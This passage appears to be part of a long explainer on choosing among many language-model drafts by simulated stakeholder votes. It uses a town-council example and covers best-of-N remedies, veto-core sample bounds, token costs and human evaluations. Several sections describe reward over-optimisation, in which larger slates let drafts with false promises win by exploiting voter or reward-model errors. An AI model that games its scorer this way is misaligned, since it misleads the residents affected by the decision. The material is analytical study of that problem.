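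In the shuttle-bus example, best-of-N almost always returns a false promise once the slate is very large. Drawing from the top sixteenth limits the chance of one to 32 per cent, since false promises are 2 per cent of all drafts and all fall in that sixteenth. Drawing from the top sixth limits it to 12 per cent and gives an expected quality of about 1.0, higher than best-of-N achieves at any N. But the council would need to know roughly how common the bad drafts were to choose a sixth as the cutoff. Sriraman and Block say that M still needs tuning, and expect people to keep using ordinary best-of-N when they can choose N well.

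### Which remedies work for a vote

Pessimism needs scores whose differences mean something. The council could use it with summed chances of acceptance, but not with rankings alone.

Drawing at random from the top of the list requires only a ranking, which the Borda count provides. The theory also carries over reasonably well, because on a large slate a draft's Borda score is close to the share of the model's ordinary drafts that it beats, averaged over the voters. The score is therefore almost a fixed property of the draft, like a reward model's score. Under plurality or instant runoff, a draft's success depends much more on which other drafts are on the slate, and the proofs don't cover that. As with maximal lotteries, the council should publish the random draw.

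A third remedy looks for a winner that does not depend on a single draft's score. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, start from the fact that best-of-N can give different answers on different runs. In one of their maths examples, it was right less than 80 per cent of the time even with a large N, though a single sample was right only 30 per cent of the time. The right answer was still the most likely result of a run, so repeating the whole process and taking the most common result would have found it. To avoid paying for the repeats, they reuse the same samples:

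1. The program generates and scores N answers.
2. It draws m of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, and notes the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. It repeats the draw thousands of times, which takes almost no computation, and returns the most common final answer.

Each draw must contain fewer answers than the slate. If the draw size m equalled the slate size N, the top-scoring answer would appear in about 63 per cent of draws and win all of those, so the method would always choose the same answer as best-of-N. Setting m near the square root of N worked well. In tests with three small language models, two reward models and five sets of questions, the method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations. For one model on a set of maths problems, it raised accuracy from 64 to 70 per cent with 128 samples.

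The method needs answers that match exactly, and Rakhsha and colleagues limit it to tasks with a final answer. If every draft is different, the top-scoring draft wins more draws than any other, so the method again returns the same draft as best-of-N. To avoid this, the council could first group the drafts by position. Suppose the highest-scoring of 16 drafts proposes closing the street at all hours, and the next five propose closing it from ten to four. With m = 4, closure at all hours wins 23 per cent of the draws and closure from ten to four wins 62 per cent. The council would then publish the best draft in the winning group. A single overrated draft could not win this way unless the others in its group also scored well. But the method favours positions that the model writes often, and whoever defines the groups can influence the result. The method has also not been tested on votes.

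### Whether a varied electorate is harder to fool

One argument for voting is that many judges are harder to fool than one. A bad draft can win under a single reward model by exploiting an error in that model, but to win a vote it may have to mislead voters with quite different interests. If each of 30 voters independently has a 20 per cent chance of overrating a particular bad draft, a majority will overrate it about once in 19,000 times. Even with 1,000 such drafts, the chance that at least one fools a majority is only about 5 per cent.

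The calculation assumes that voters make errors independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, an electorate of any size is worth at most five independent voters. A majority of five overrates a bad draft 5.8 per cent of the time, and has a 61 per cent chance of overrating at least one in a slate of 16 bad drafts. Five independent voters only roughly approximate 30 correlated ones, but shared errors clearly remove most of the protection that 30 independent voters would give.

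Simulated stakeholders can vote differently and still share the same errors. If the same base model plays the café owner and the cycling student, both may make the same mistake about the shuttle bus. Adding a third persona with different interests would not help, but adding a voter with access to the council's budget might.

A voting rule with a strong veto should make a flawed draft less likely to win when some voters notice the flaw, since two of 30 residents can be enough to block it. Under plurality, a flawed draft can win if the largest bloc of voters misses the flaw, even if other voters notice it. No voting rule can help if every voter makes the same mistake.

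There is little direct evidence for or against this claim. Schweisthal and colleagues cite a study by Coste and colleagues that found, according to its title, that ensembles of reward models help mitigate over-optimisation. But the models in such an ensemble are all meant to predict the same score, whereas simulated residents are supposed to disagree. To test the claim, researchers would have to increase N with a varied electorate, a uniform one and a single scorer, and have real people judge the winners. Until someone does, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis for errors that the voters don't share, but probably false for errors they do.

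### How many drafts it takes to find common ground

Theorists also study how many samples a vote needs to find a draft that no group can block, which is the standard set by the proportional veto core. This work does not measure average quality. Chooi and colleagues ask whether the Habermas Machine's 16 statements per simulated vote, and the four winners it puts to participants, are enough.

If the winner must be acceptable relative to everything the model might write, not only the slate, some slack, ε, is unavoidable. Suppose residents always prefer a draft with more flower beds, and each extra bed halves the chance that the model writes the draft. Whatever draft the council picks, everyone prefers one with another bed, so with no slack the residents can block every draft. With ε = 0.1, a group of 30 per cent of the voters can block a draft only if its members all prefer more than 80 per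 cent of the model's output to it.

For any ε above zero, drafts that meet the standard make up at least a share ε of the model's output. To prove this, let the V voters take turns striking out their least favorite remaining drafts, each removing a share (1 − ε)/V of the output. A share ε is left at the end. Suppose every member of a group T prefers all the drafts in some set S to one of the surviving drafts. Each member struck out only drafts they like less than that surviving draft, so none from S. Together they struck out a share (1 − ε)|T|/V, so S makes up at most 1 − |T|/V + ε of the output. Blocking the surviving draft requires a larger S, so T cannot block it.

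The number of samples follows from this. Each sample misses the acceptable drafts with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so N independent samples all miss them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). To keep this risk down to δ, it is enough to take

N = ln(1/δ) / ε

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 30 drafts are needed. With the same ε, a slate of 16 contains an acceptable draft with probability at least 81 per cent.

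Finding out which draft it is can take far more. To guarantee success with probability 1 − δ when randomly drawn voters strike out one draft each, Chooi and colleagues use a slate of

N = (8/ε²) × ln( (32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ)) )

and N − 1 strikes. The table shows both numbers for δ = 0.05.

| Slack, ε | Least chance that 16 drafts contain an acceptable one | Drafts needed for a 95% chance of containing one | Drafts used to guarantee finding one |
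|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 15 | 2,390 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 30 | 10,777 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 60 | 47,920 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 300 | 1.47 million |

At ε = 0.1, about 10,800 voters must each find their least favourite among as many as 10,800 drafts. If they can compare only two drafts at a time, that takes 58 million comparisons.

The last draft left must be in the core of the sampled drafts and sampled voters, by the same argument as before. If a group could block it, each member would have struck out one draft, and none of those drafts would be in the set the group prefers to it. That would leave too few drafts for the set to be large enough to block.

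The proof must still show that a draft acceptable in the sample is acceptable in general. If a sampled draft fails the general standard, then some group T and set S block it, and their shares of the voters and of the model's output add up to more than 1 + ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, both shares are very likely to drop by at most ε/4 in the sample. They then still add up to more than 1, so the draft fails in the sample too. The proof checks only one blocking group for each of the N sampled drafts, not every possible group of voters, so the size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. The chance that any of the N checks goes wrong is at most 2N × e^(−Nε²/8), and the formula for N makes this smaller than δ.

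Chooi and colleagues also prove that any procedure needs at least a constant multiple of ln(1/δ)/ε² samples in the worst case. They return to the evenly divided electorate with two options, where the acceptable option is whichever one the model writes more often. If the model writes one of them slightly more than 50 + 100ε per cent of the time, finding the acceptable option is like working out which side a biased coin favours. The error in an estimated share shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many samples. They use a similar example, with equally common options and a slightly lopsided electorate, to prove the same bound for the number of questions to voters.

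The upper and lower limits grow at the same rate but differ in size. With ε = 0.1, the coin lands on one side about 60 per cent of the time, and a majority of about 65 tosses identifies that side with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee requires 10,777 samples. The hardest real case could need any number in between, so the larger figure is a poor guide to how many drafts the council should write.

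### Why 20 statements were enough in simulation

When Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules, they gave each rule only 20 statements and 20 voters. The veto rule's winners still had an average critical epsilon of 0.0014 or less on every topic. The test was much easier than the worst case in several ways.

In the worst case, there are two nearly tied options and only one is acceptable. The simulated slates, by contrast, contained many statements with broad support. A statement picked at random had an average critical epsilon of about 0.06 on abortion and 0.011 or less on the other five topics, so on most topics a typical statement already met the standard of ε = 0.1 without any vote.

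The test population was also small, so each rule was given a fifth of all the statements and voters. The theorem, by contrast, must hold for an unlimited supply of statements, about which the sample may provide very little information. Since GPT-5 mini wrote all the statements and cast all the votes, the simulated voters may have found common ground more easily than real people would.

The result is good evidence that the bound of 10,777 is far higher than necessary for slates like these. Every slate had 20 candidates, so the result does not show that 20 is the right number, and ten might have done as well.

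There seem to be almost no experiments that vary the number of candidates while simulated stakeholders choose the winner. Freedman changed the jury and the voting rule but always used ten responses per question, and both DeepMind systems used 16. Nearly all measurements of larger sets of candidates come from single scores on questions with a checkable answer.

### Choosing N from a pilot

The council therefore has to find its own N by asking real people to judge winners chosen from different numbers of candidates. It cannot rely on the simulated scores, because in the shuttle-bus example they would keep rising while the residents' benefit fell.

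Schweisthal and colleagues offer a way to do this for a single score when human judgements are scarce. They assume that the operator has a record of past requests, with one answer to each and one human rating of that answer. If a share F of the model's answers to the request score below the recorded one, and no two scores tie, then choosing the best of N makes that answer

N × F^(N−1)

times as likely as it was before. Extra unrated samples are enough to estimate F. The operator can then estimate the value of any N by weighting the old ratings, and use a model's predicted ratings to make the estimate more precise. At N = 16, a draft at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 14, while an average draft gets almost none. Few recorded answers score that highly, so a large N gets an imprecise estimate. In one of their synthetic tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval was nearly nine times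 as wide for N = 256 as for N = 8.

To allow for this, the safer rule computes a cautious lower limit for each N's improvement over a single sample, adjusted for how many values of N are compared, and picks the N with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it uses N = 1. On maths problems with a strong language model and a weak reward model, always using 256 samples often did worse than taking one, and the safer rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimate.

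The weighting would work approximately for the Borda count, but a rule such as instant runoff has no fixed score for calculating F. A more direct pilot works for any rule. For each past request, the model writes 64 drafts in a row. The simulated residents then vote on the first four, the first 16 and all 64, and real residents compare the winners with one another and with the first draft. Because each slate contains the smaller ones, the same draft often wins more than once, so each request produces about 3.25 different texts to judge instead of four.

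If residents prefer the winner from 64 drafts to the winner from 16 in 60 per cent of comparisons, the council needs about 92 comparisons before the margin of error is smaller than the lead. The two winners differ in about three quarters of requests, so the council needs about 125 requests if one resident judges each pair. It should also look at the results for permit holders and other small groups separately, since a larger slate could improve the average while making their results worse. That would take more judgements from those groups.

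N need not be the same for every request. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) study self-consistency, in which a program returns the most common answer. Their program adds samples one at a time and stops when there is strong enough evidence that the leading answer is truly the most common. The calculation allows for answers that have not appeared yet. With an open OpenAI model on a set of maths problems, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100.

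For the high street, the council could stop when several new drafts in a row have failed to change the winning position. This saves effort on requests where one proposal is clearly ahead, but a stable winner is only evidence that more drafts would not change the vote, not that the residents would agree. If the 30 simulated voters share an error, they will quickly settle on the wrong draft. The rule also needs a fixed limit on the number of drafts, which the council can set from the pilot and must publish in advance so that nobody can keep sampling until a favourite wins.

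There must also be enough drafts for the less common positions to appear. If the model proposes keeping the street open in 3 per cent of drafts, the same calculation as for the core gives 100 drafts for a 95 per cent chance of including one. If quality in the pilot peaks well before 100, the council should ask the model for that position directly instead of enlarging the slate. If the residents in the pilot do not clearly prefer the winner from any slate to the model's first draft, the cautious choice is to generate one draft (N = 1) and skip the vote.

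## What the procedure costs and how to make it cheaper

Skipping the vote also saves most of the money, because judging drafts usually costs more than writing them. For the high street, the model writes 4,800 tokens of drafts, but the simulated residents may have to read more than three million tokens, depending on the voting method.

### Counting the tokens

Suppliers of language models generally charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. If p_r is the price of reading a token and p_w the price of writing one, a vote costs

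cost = N × (Q·p_r + L·p_w) + M × (R·p_r + W·p_w) + counting

The first term covers generating N drafts of L tokens each in response to a request of Q tokens. The second covers M judging calls, each with R input tokens and W output tokens. Counting 30 ballots over 16 drafts takes at most a few thousand arithmetic operations, which adds almost nothing to the total.

If the request has 100 tokens, each persona 200 and each draft 300, a call that scores one draft uses 600 input tokens, one that compares two drafts uses 900, and one that ranks the whole slate uses 5,100.

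| How 30 residents judge 16 drafts | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One score per draft | 480 | 288,000 |
| One ranking per resident | 30 | 153,000 |
| All pairs | 3,600 | 3,240,000 |

Asking for a ranking uses the fewest tokens because each resident's persona and the request appear in only one call. But a model that ranks a long list in one reply may follow the list's existing order. Ranking in two stages, starting with the top four and bottom four, raises the total to 234,000 tokens.

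Pairwise comparison needs many more tokens as the slate grows. With 32 drafts, scores and rankings need about twice as many tokens, while comparing every pair takes 13.4 million. Chooi and colleagues had even more reason to avoid it, because one set of their ballots, with 100 personas and 100 statements, would have taken 495,000 comparisons, and their main experiment used 60 sets.

### Waiting time

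The user's wait depends more on how many calls must run one after another than on the total number of calls. Suppose a draft takes six seconds to write and a judging call takes one. If the supplier runs the calls in each stage at once, the 16 drafts are ready after six seconds and the 480 scores a second later. One at a time, the same calls would take almost ten minutes.

Most suppliers limit how many calls a customer can make at once. With a limit of 60, scoring takes eight seconds and comparing all pairs takes a minute, while the 30 rankings still take about a second. The two-stage ranking takes two seconds because the model can't rank the remaining drafts until the first stage is finished.

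### Voters that share one model

Personalised reward models can avoid most of the reading. In the low-rank design that Freedman uses, the basis functions are reward heads, small output layers on top of one shared model. The model reads the request with each of the 16 drafts once, at 400 tokens per pass, for a total of 6,400 tokens. Each pass produces a short list of numbers. A resident's score for a draft is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that resident's weight for it, so 30 ballots require 480 small weighted sums.

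An extra voter adds almost no computation in this design. The worst-case bound required 423 voters for 16 drafts. That many would take about four million tokens with separately scored personas, but still only 6,400 with reward heads.

Most of the work comes before the first vote, in learning the basis functions and collecting the residents' comparisons. If 30 residents each make ten comparisons at two minutes each, the council needs ten hours of their time in total. It can then reuse the same weights for many requests.

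### Striking out drafts one at a time

In the veto procedure that Chooi and colleagues analyse, residents drawn at random each strike out one draft, so they don't need to fill in complete ballots. Reducing 16 drafts to one takes 15 removals. If the residents can only compare pairs, the first removal takes 15 comparisons, the next takes 14, and so on, for a total of 120. That takes 108,000 tokens, a thirtieth of what it would take for every resident to compare every pair. If each resident instead reads all the remaining drafts together and names the worst, the 15 calls take 45,000 input tokens in total.

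Saving tokens this way makes the procedure slower, because each removal depends on the one before. A faster version draws the 15 residents in advance and has them all rank the full slate at the same time. This uses 76,500 tokens but takes only about a second, and a program can then make the removals from the rankings.

With so few draws, some residents never vote. If two of the 30 are permit holders, there is a 36 per cent chance that neither votes.

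Chooi and colleagues also prove that, for n voters and m drafts, any method that relies on pairwise comparisons and always finds a draft in the proportional veto core needs a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to n × m. When there is exactly one more draft than voters, the minimum in the worst case is n × m / 2. For 15 voters and 16 drafts this is 120 comparisons, which the simple procedure already achieves.

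A small example with two voters and drafts A, B and C shows where the limit comes from. Suppose we know that either both voters rank A second to last, one with B last and the other with C last, or one voter ranks A last. A is in the core only in the first case. To confirm that case, we need to find one voter who ranks B below A and another who ranks C below A. If we ask the first voter about B and learn that B is above A, we still have to ask that voter about C and the second voter about B, which makes three comparisons. The proof shows that equally unhelpful answers can force 120 comparisons when there are 15 voters.

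This rules out any sequence of pairwise questions that would always work with, say, 60 comparisons. Fewer comparisons may still be enough with luck on an easy slate, or if we accept a draft that is only close to the core or use another voting rule. The result doesn't apply to a model that returns a whole ranking in one call, or to reward heads, which provide every comparison after 16 passes. The proofs use slates with more drafts than voters, so they don't give an exact minimum for 30 voters and 16 drafts.

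For larger slates, each voter may have to strike out several drafts. Chooi and colleagues' method for this uses about 3.33 × n × m comparisons, less than seven times their lower limit.

### A bill for one vote

Prices differ between models and change often, so these estimates use assumed prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, one draft costs about a third of a cent and 16 drafts cost about five cents. The table adds the cost of judging, assuming that a ranking takes 50 tokens to write and a score or comparison takes five.

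| How the residents judge | Total cost | With 500 tokens of reasoning per call |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking per resident | $0.37 | $0.52 |
| One score per draft | $0.65 | $3.05 |
| All pairs | $6.71 | $24.71 |

When there are many calls, written reasoning is the largest cost. A council that wants its simulated residents to think before voting should therefore ask them for rankings, which need fewer calls, provided checks show that the rankings don't just copy the order in which the answers were listed.

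The cheapest vote in the table costs 37 cents, about 116 times as much as a single draft. That hardly matters for one decision, but an assistant that held a vote on each of 10,000 requests a day would cost about $3,700 a day, compared with $32 for single drafts.

### Reading shared text once

The numbers a language model computes for each token depend only on that token and the text before it, so a server can store them and reuse them for any other call that begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching.

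Putting the request and the slate before the persona in every ranking call lets the server process those 4,900 tokens once, and then only 200 new tokens for each resident. This cuts the total from 153,000 tokens to 10,900. If the persona comes first, the calls differ from the first word and the server can't reuse any of that work. Suppliers usually still charge a reduced price for stored text, so the bill falls by less than the token count. If that price is a tenth of the normal reading price, the 37-cent vote would cost about 12 cents.

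But this works only if all residents see the drafts in the same order, so position bias can push many ballots in the same direction. One compromise is five random orders with six residents each. The vote then costs about 15 cents, and each order affects only a fifth of the ballots. Scoring each draft in a separate call avoids this problem, and if the persona comes last in each call, caching reduces the new tokens from 288,000 to 100,900.

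Moving the persona to the end could also change how well the model plays the resident. Before relying on the saving, the council should compare ballots from both layouts with real ballots.

### Screening out drafts before the vote

A reward model that needs little compute could score all 16 drafts, and the residents would rank only the four with the highest scores. Each ranking call would then have 1,500 input tokens, and the total for 30 residents would fall from 153,000 to 45,000.

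With this saving, a single scorer again decides which proposals reach the vote. A draft that protects disabled parking may get a mediocre average score and be eliminated before any permit holder votes. Also, if five near-identical versions of the ten-to-four closure score highest, they fill all four places, and a clone-proof voting rule can't bring back the proposals they displaced.

The council can reduce both risks by reserving places among the finalists. It could group the drafts by position, keep the best one from each group, and add the favourite of any stakeholder group left without an acceptable draft. Reward heads suit this step because they can roughly score the drafts for every resident with little computation. Personas could then judge the finalists more carefully.

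Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, mention an earlier method by Sun and colleagues that stops generating unpromising answers partway through. This saves the most money when writing the answers is the main expense. Here, stopping half the drafts halfway would save 1,200 written tokens, or about one cent of the 37. It could also discard a draft whose important concession comes in the last paragraph.

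### Stopping early

A program can also write drafts in stages and stop once it has a good enough answer. How much this saves depends on how the residents judge. If they score each draft separately, stopping after eight instead of 16 halves the computation. But if they rank the drafts, every new draft requires new rankings. Repeating the vote after each draft from the fourth to the sixteenth would require reading about 1.3 million tokens, more than eight times as many as ranking all 16 once.

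Computation can also fall by a smaller share than the number of samples. When Komiyama and colleagues stopped sampling answers to maths problems early, they saved a smaller share of the tokens than of the samples, because their program stopped first on easy problems, which tended to have short answers.

Rho and Lee divide the samples into small batches and stop when the best answer so far is acceptable. To define "acceptable", they let the people who compare answers reject all of them. The reward model then gives each answer a score

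R = ln( P(choose the answer) / P(reject everything) )

so an answer with a score above zero is more likely to be chosen than rejected. Stopping at the first answer above zero made generation more than 22 per cent faster on average than always producing 32 answers.

They also tested a stricter version, because a larger batch gives more bad answers a chance to score above zero by mistake. In their experiment, the number of unacceptable answers that ordinary best-of-N approved rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. The stricter version sets the threshold τ for N samples by

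F(τ)^N = F(0)

where F(s) is the share of answers to difficult requests that score s or less. If 97 per cent of such answers score zero or less, the best of 16 must reach roughly the top 0.2 per cent to pass. With two batches of 16, this reduced the number of mistaken approvals from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

The test used a very small language model that completed film reviews. A program that measures how positive a text sounds replaced human judges, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how much it would save on a political question.

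For the high street, the option to reject everything could be to leave the street as it is. The council might write four drafts at a time and stop when at least 25 of the 30 residents prefer one of them to no change. Ranking each batch takes 45,000 tokens, and ranking four batches takes more than ranking all 16 drafts together. If each batch has a 50 per cent chance of producing a draft that meets the threshold, the council uses about 84,000 tokens on average. If the chance is about 11 per cent, it uses as many tokens on average as ranking all 16 together. Stopping early also favours positions that the model writes often, since a rare proposal may never reach the residents.

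The council can also stop collecting ballots early. Under the Borda count with 16 drafts, one ballot can change the gap between two drafts by at most 15 points. If a draft leads every rival by more than 150 points after 20 ballots, the last ten can't change the winner. Such a large lead will be uncommon. Stopping at a smaller lead saves more ballots but could change the result, and the council must then poll residents in random order so that it doesn't always skip the same groups.

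### Consulting fewer residents

Collecting rankings from all 1,000 simulated people in a pool would require processing 5.1 million tokens. The router that Kraiczy and colleagues propose uses a small model to make a prediction for each person, then consults only a few of them. If it picks ten, their rankings take 51,000 tokens. The small model must also process 1,000 summaries together with the request, which adds about 300,000 tokens if the summaries are as long as the council's personas.

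Choosing the ten also takes computation. According to Kraiczy and colleagues, the running time of an earlier version of their selection method grew with k²n⁴, where n is the size of the pool and k the number of people chosen. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, that is 100 trillion steps, or more than a day at a billion steps per second. The running time of their own version grows with n² log n, which is about ten million steps here, or a hundredth of a second. Both figures ignore constant factors, but the difference is large enough to decide whether a user could wait for the result. A similarly fast version of the earlier method has since been published.

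For an electorate of 30 that already has reserved seats, dropping 20 people to save about 20 cents doesn't seem worthwhile. If the council picked the remaining ten at random, two permit holders would both be left out 44 per cent of the time.

### Training a model on past winners

A language model could be trained on the requests and winning drafts from many council votes so that it learns to write such drafts directly, a form of distillation. Each later request would then cost a third of a cent instead of 37 cents. Collecting 10,000 votes would cost about $3,700, which the savings would repay after roughly another 10,000 requests, not counting the cost of training.

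The model would no longer be frozen, and the council would lose the ballots. Changing the voting rule or the electorate would require training again. The electorate's values would also stay as they were at the time of training. Freedman illustrates the danger by imagining that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to study artificial intelligence had succeeded and aligned a widely used system to the values of their time.

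Training on winners can also multiply the voters' mistakes. In the shuttle-bus example, drafts with false promises made up 2 per cent of the total but won 28 per cent of the votes held on slates of 16. A model that imitated the winners accurately would make a false promise in 28 per cent of its drafts. If the council then used that model to write new slates of 16, more than 99 per cent of the slates would contain at least one false promise.

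A safer option is to leave the writer unchanged and train a single reward model to predict the result of the vote. Like the reward heads, it would read 16 drafts in 6,400 tokens, but it wouldn't produce a separate score for each resident. This suits the Borda count better than instant runoff, where a draft's success depends more on its rivals. The council could hold the full vote on a random 2 per cent of requests, at an average cost of less than a cent per request, and compare the winners for each group of residents. If they began to differ, it could go back to full votes while it retrained the predictor. This check would only show whether the predictor matched the simulated residents, so the council would still need real people to find errors they shared.

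### When a vote is worth paying for

For a single important decision, saving money on computation is a weak reason to choose a cheaper ballot. Even comparing all pairs with written reasoning costs about $25 at the assumed prices, which is probably less than an hour of an official's time costs. Real residents could also rank the drafts for a modest sum. The sixteen drafts contain about 3,600 words, which a resident might read and rank in 20 minutes. At $20 an hour, ten residents would cost about $67, plus recruitment. For a decision as lasting as closing the high street, the council should pay for residents' rankings and use the simulated vote to prepare the slate.

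At the other extreme, a question about bin collection has a correct answer, so 30 ballots would add expense and delay without settling any disagreement.

The vote is most worth paying for on requests that divide residents but come too often for the council to consult people each time, such as replies to complaints about parking rules or summaries of disputed planning applications. If 1 per cent of 10,000 daily requests are of this kind, voting only on those cuts the daily bill from $3,700 to about $69. Someone has to decide which requests qualify, and a request wrongly treated as routine gets no vote. The council should publish its criteria and let residents ask for a vote on any answer produced without one.

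## Testing the whole procedure against people and simpler methods

A simulated vote is worth the extra computation only if real residents prefer the winning draft to the one they would have got without the vote. A few experiments have asked people to judge winners chosen this way. Most tested a larger system, so the effect of the simulated vote has to be separated from the effects of better writing and of votes by real people.

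### What choosing adds to writing

Bakker and colleagues ran the most direct test, because the people who rated the winning candidate were the same people whose votes the system had simulated. Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model generated 16 consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each statement. The program returned the statement with the highest average prediction, and the members rated it on a seven-point scale.

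The researchers had fine-tuned the language model on statements that earlier participants rated highly for quality. To separate this training from the vote, they also showed members a single sample from the tuned model, and statements from the untuned model with and without worked examples in its prompt. In the main comparison, 530 people judged questions on topics the system had met in training. A logistic regression gave these differences in agreement, in log-odds:

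| Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the simulated vote, against one sample from the tuned model | 0.12 | 0.047 |
| One sample from the tuned model, against the untuned model with examples | 0.40 | 0.055 |
| Untuned model with examples, against the same model without them | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The vote therefore provided less than a quarter of the improvement over the untuned model with examples, and fine-tuning provided the rest. The vote's effect of 0.12 multiplies the odds of a more favourable rating by about 1.13, compared with 1.49 for fine-tuning. Its 95 per cent interval is about 0.03 to 0.21, so the real effect could be very small. The vote's winners did better than single samples on the lowest rating in each group as well as on the average, which is encouraging for minorities.

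It is also unclear why people preferred the winners. The winners received more top ratings for quality than single samples did, so the vote may have helped partly by picking better-written statements. A reward model with no information about the group might have done that equally well, but none of these comparisons includes one.

A further test shows that the system as a whole responded to the group's views. For some statements, the researchers secretly left out one or two members' opinions. Excluded members' agreement was 0.47 points lower than included members', while their quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. But the writing model had not seen the excluded opinions either, so the lower agreement can't be attributed to the vote alone.

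The paper's most striking figures also measure the whole system. Members preferred the best of three machine statements to the best of the other members' opinions 65 per cent of the time, or 59.5 per cent on unfamiliar topics. This was a fairly easy test because members had written those opinions to state their own views, not to find agreement. On questions that divided a group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the same machine statement in 40.8 per cent of rounds.

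### Invented audiences and a frozen model

Liu and colleagues tested something closer to the council's procedure, because they did not change the language model's weights. They gave GPT-4 eight situations in which someone has to find the right words, such as an airline representative speaking to the press after a crash. GPT-4 wrote four pieces of advice for each situation, one of them deliberately unorthodox. It then wrote three messages for each piece of advice and three for each pair, which made 30 candidates. It invented the relevant audiences, gave each a weight, and compared the candidates in pairs from each audience's point of view. The procedure selected the candidate with the highest weighted total of wins, which is in effect a weighted Borda count.

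Next, 652 people in the United Kingdom rated the candidates from 0 to 10 for how well each would serve the speaker's goal. Each candidate received 20 ratings. In the table below, "agreement" is the share of pairs of candidates that the simulated audiences and the human raters put in the same order.

| Situation | Average candidate | Winner of the simulated vote | Gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
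| Plane crash | 6.03 | 7.95 | 1.92 | 63% |
| Marriage argument | 6.18 | 7.80 | 1.62 | 65% |
| Barista and customer | 4.08 | 5.40 | 1.32 | 64% |
| Product launch | 6.03 | 7.05 | 1.02 | 67% |
| Sharing secrets | 5.36 | 5.55 | 0.19 | 78% |
| White lie on a date | 6.75 | 6.70 | −0.05 | 43% |
| Bargaining | 5.95 | 5.85 | −0.10 | 53% |
| Dating profile | 5.41 | 5.05 | −0.36 | 41% |

On average, the vote raised the rating by 0.70 points. GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged 5.60, slightly below the average candidate's 5.72, so nearly all of the winners' lead over an ordinary answer came from the vote. But with only eight situations, a 95 per cent interval for the average gain runs from about −0.04 to 1.43.

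The gain averages 0.86 standard deviations of the candidates' ratings. A perfect judge, always picking the best of 30 candidates, would gain about 2.04 standard deviations if ratings followed a normal curve. Under the simple model used earlier for choosing N, the ratio of these gains implies a correlation of about 0.42 between the simulated votes and people's ratings. This estimate is rough because the ratings are noisy and each situation has a single winner.

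The vote raised the rating in the five situations where agreement was above 60 per cent and slightly lowered it in the other three. Among those five, higher agreement did not mean a larger gain. The simulated audiences ranked the candidates most accurately for sharing secrets, but the vote barely raised the rating there. The largest gain came in the plane crash situation, where their judgements were less accurate overall. The vote's success depends on ranking the top candidates correctly, and agreement across all pairs is a poor measure of that.

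The bargaining result is a small example of over-optimisation. One piece of advice suggested offering to promote an artisan on social media in exchange for a discount on a vase. The simulated audiences chose a message that made this offer, but people rated messages with the offer 5.56 on average and the others 6.20. When the researchers removed the offer and repeated the vote, the winner scored 6.60. The council can't count on this remedy, because the researchers found the problem by looking at the human ratings.

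The paper overstates the method's advantage in two places. According to the text, the method beat GPT-4's ordinary answer in every situation, but the paper's figures show that it lost in the barista and dating profile situations. The paper also reports an average lead of 0.94 points over ordinary answers, but that average counts the bargaining situation twice, once with the unorthodox advice and once without. Counting it once gives a lead of 0.82 points.

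The raters were members of the public imagining themselves as the audience. Their ratings show whether invented audiences can predict what a crowd likes on average, but not whether a simulated café owner and a simulated wheelchair user differ in the way real ones do. The vote was compared with a random choice of candidate, so the gain may come from having any judge. A single GPT-4 judge with no persona might have chosen just as well.

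### Two votes in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, combines a simulated vote with a real one. Chooi and colleagues describe its two levels of voting, which fit into the whole process like this:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16 statements.
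4. The Schulze method picks one winner from the predicted rankings.
5. The program repeats this with new samples until it has four winners.
6. The members rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement.
7. The members write critiques, which the machine uses to produce revised statements.

One set of four finalists therefore starts as 64 statements, and the simulated votes discard 60 of them before any group member reads them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* explains that the researchers improved the machine through several rounds of collecting human judgements, fine-tuning the writing model and training the reward model. The writing model had read everyone's opinion, so each statement it wrote was already an attempt at a compromise.

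In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them more informative, clearer and less biased. Groups became less divided after a discussion mediated by the machine, but groups whose members only shared their opinions did not. The opinion-sharing groups are a useful control because people might move closer together simply from reading what others think.

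Neither result measures how much the simulated vote contributed. The human mediators competed against a combination of a model trained to write statements, a simulated vote and a choice by the members. An experiment could isolate the simulated vote's effect by filling the four final places at random from the model's statements and keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence is the difference of 0.12 that Bakker and colleagues measured in the machine's predecessor.

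A rough calculation suggests that the members' own vote could improve the result more than the simulated votes do, even though the members read only four statements and the simulated people read 64. Suppose the simulated votes have the correlation of 0.42 estimated above, and the members always choose the best of the four finalists. Each simulated vote then raises the quality of its winner by about 0.74 standard deviations, and the members' choice adds another 0.96. The council's procedure keeps the simulated vote but leaves out the members' vote and their critiques, so we can't expect it to match the Habermas Machine's results.

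Researchers also examined whether the final statements reflected minority views. As Chooi and colleagues explain, the researchers turned each opinion and each winning statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then estimated how much weight each member's opinion had in the winning statement. They found that minority members' opinions usually had some weight. Chooi and colleagues object that this holds only on average and doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group. A statement can also mention a minority's concern without the minority accepting the statement.

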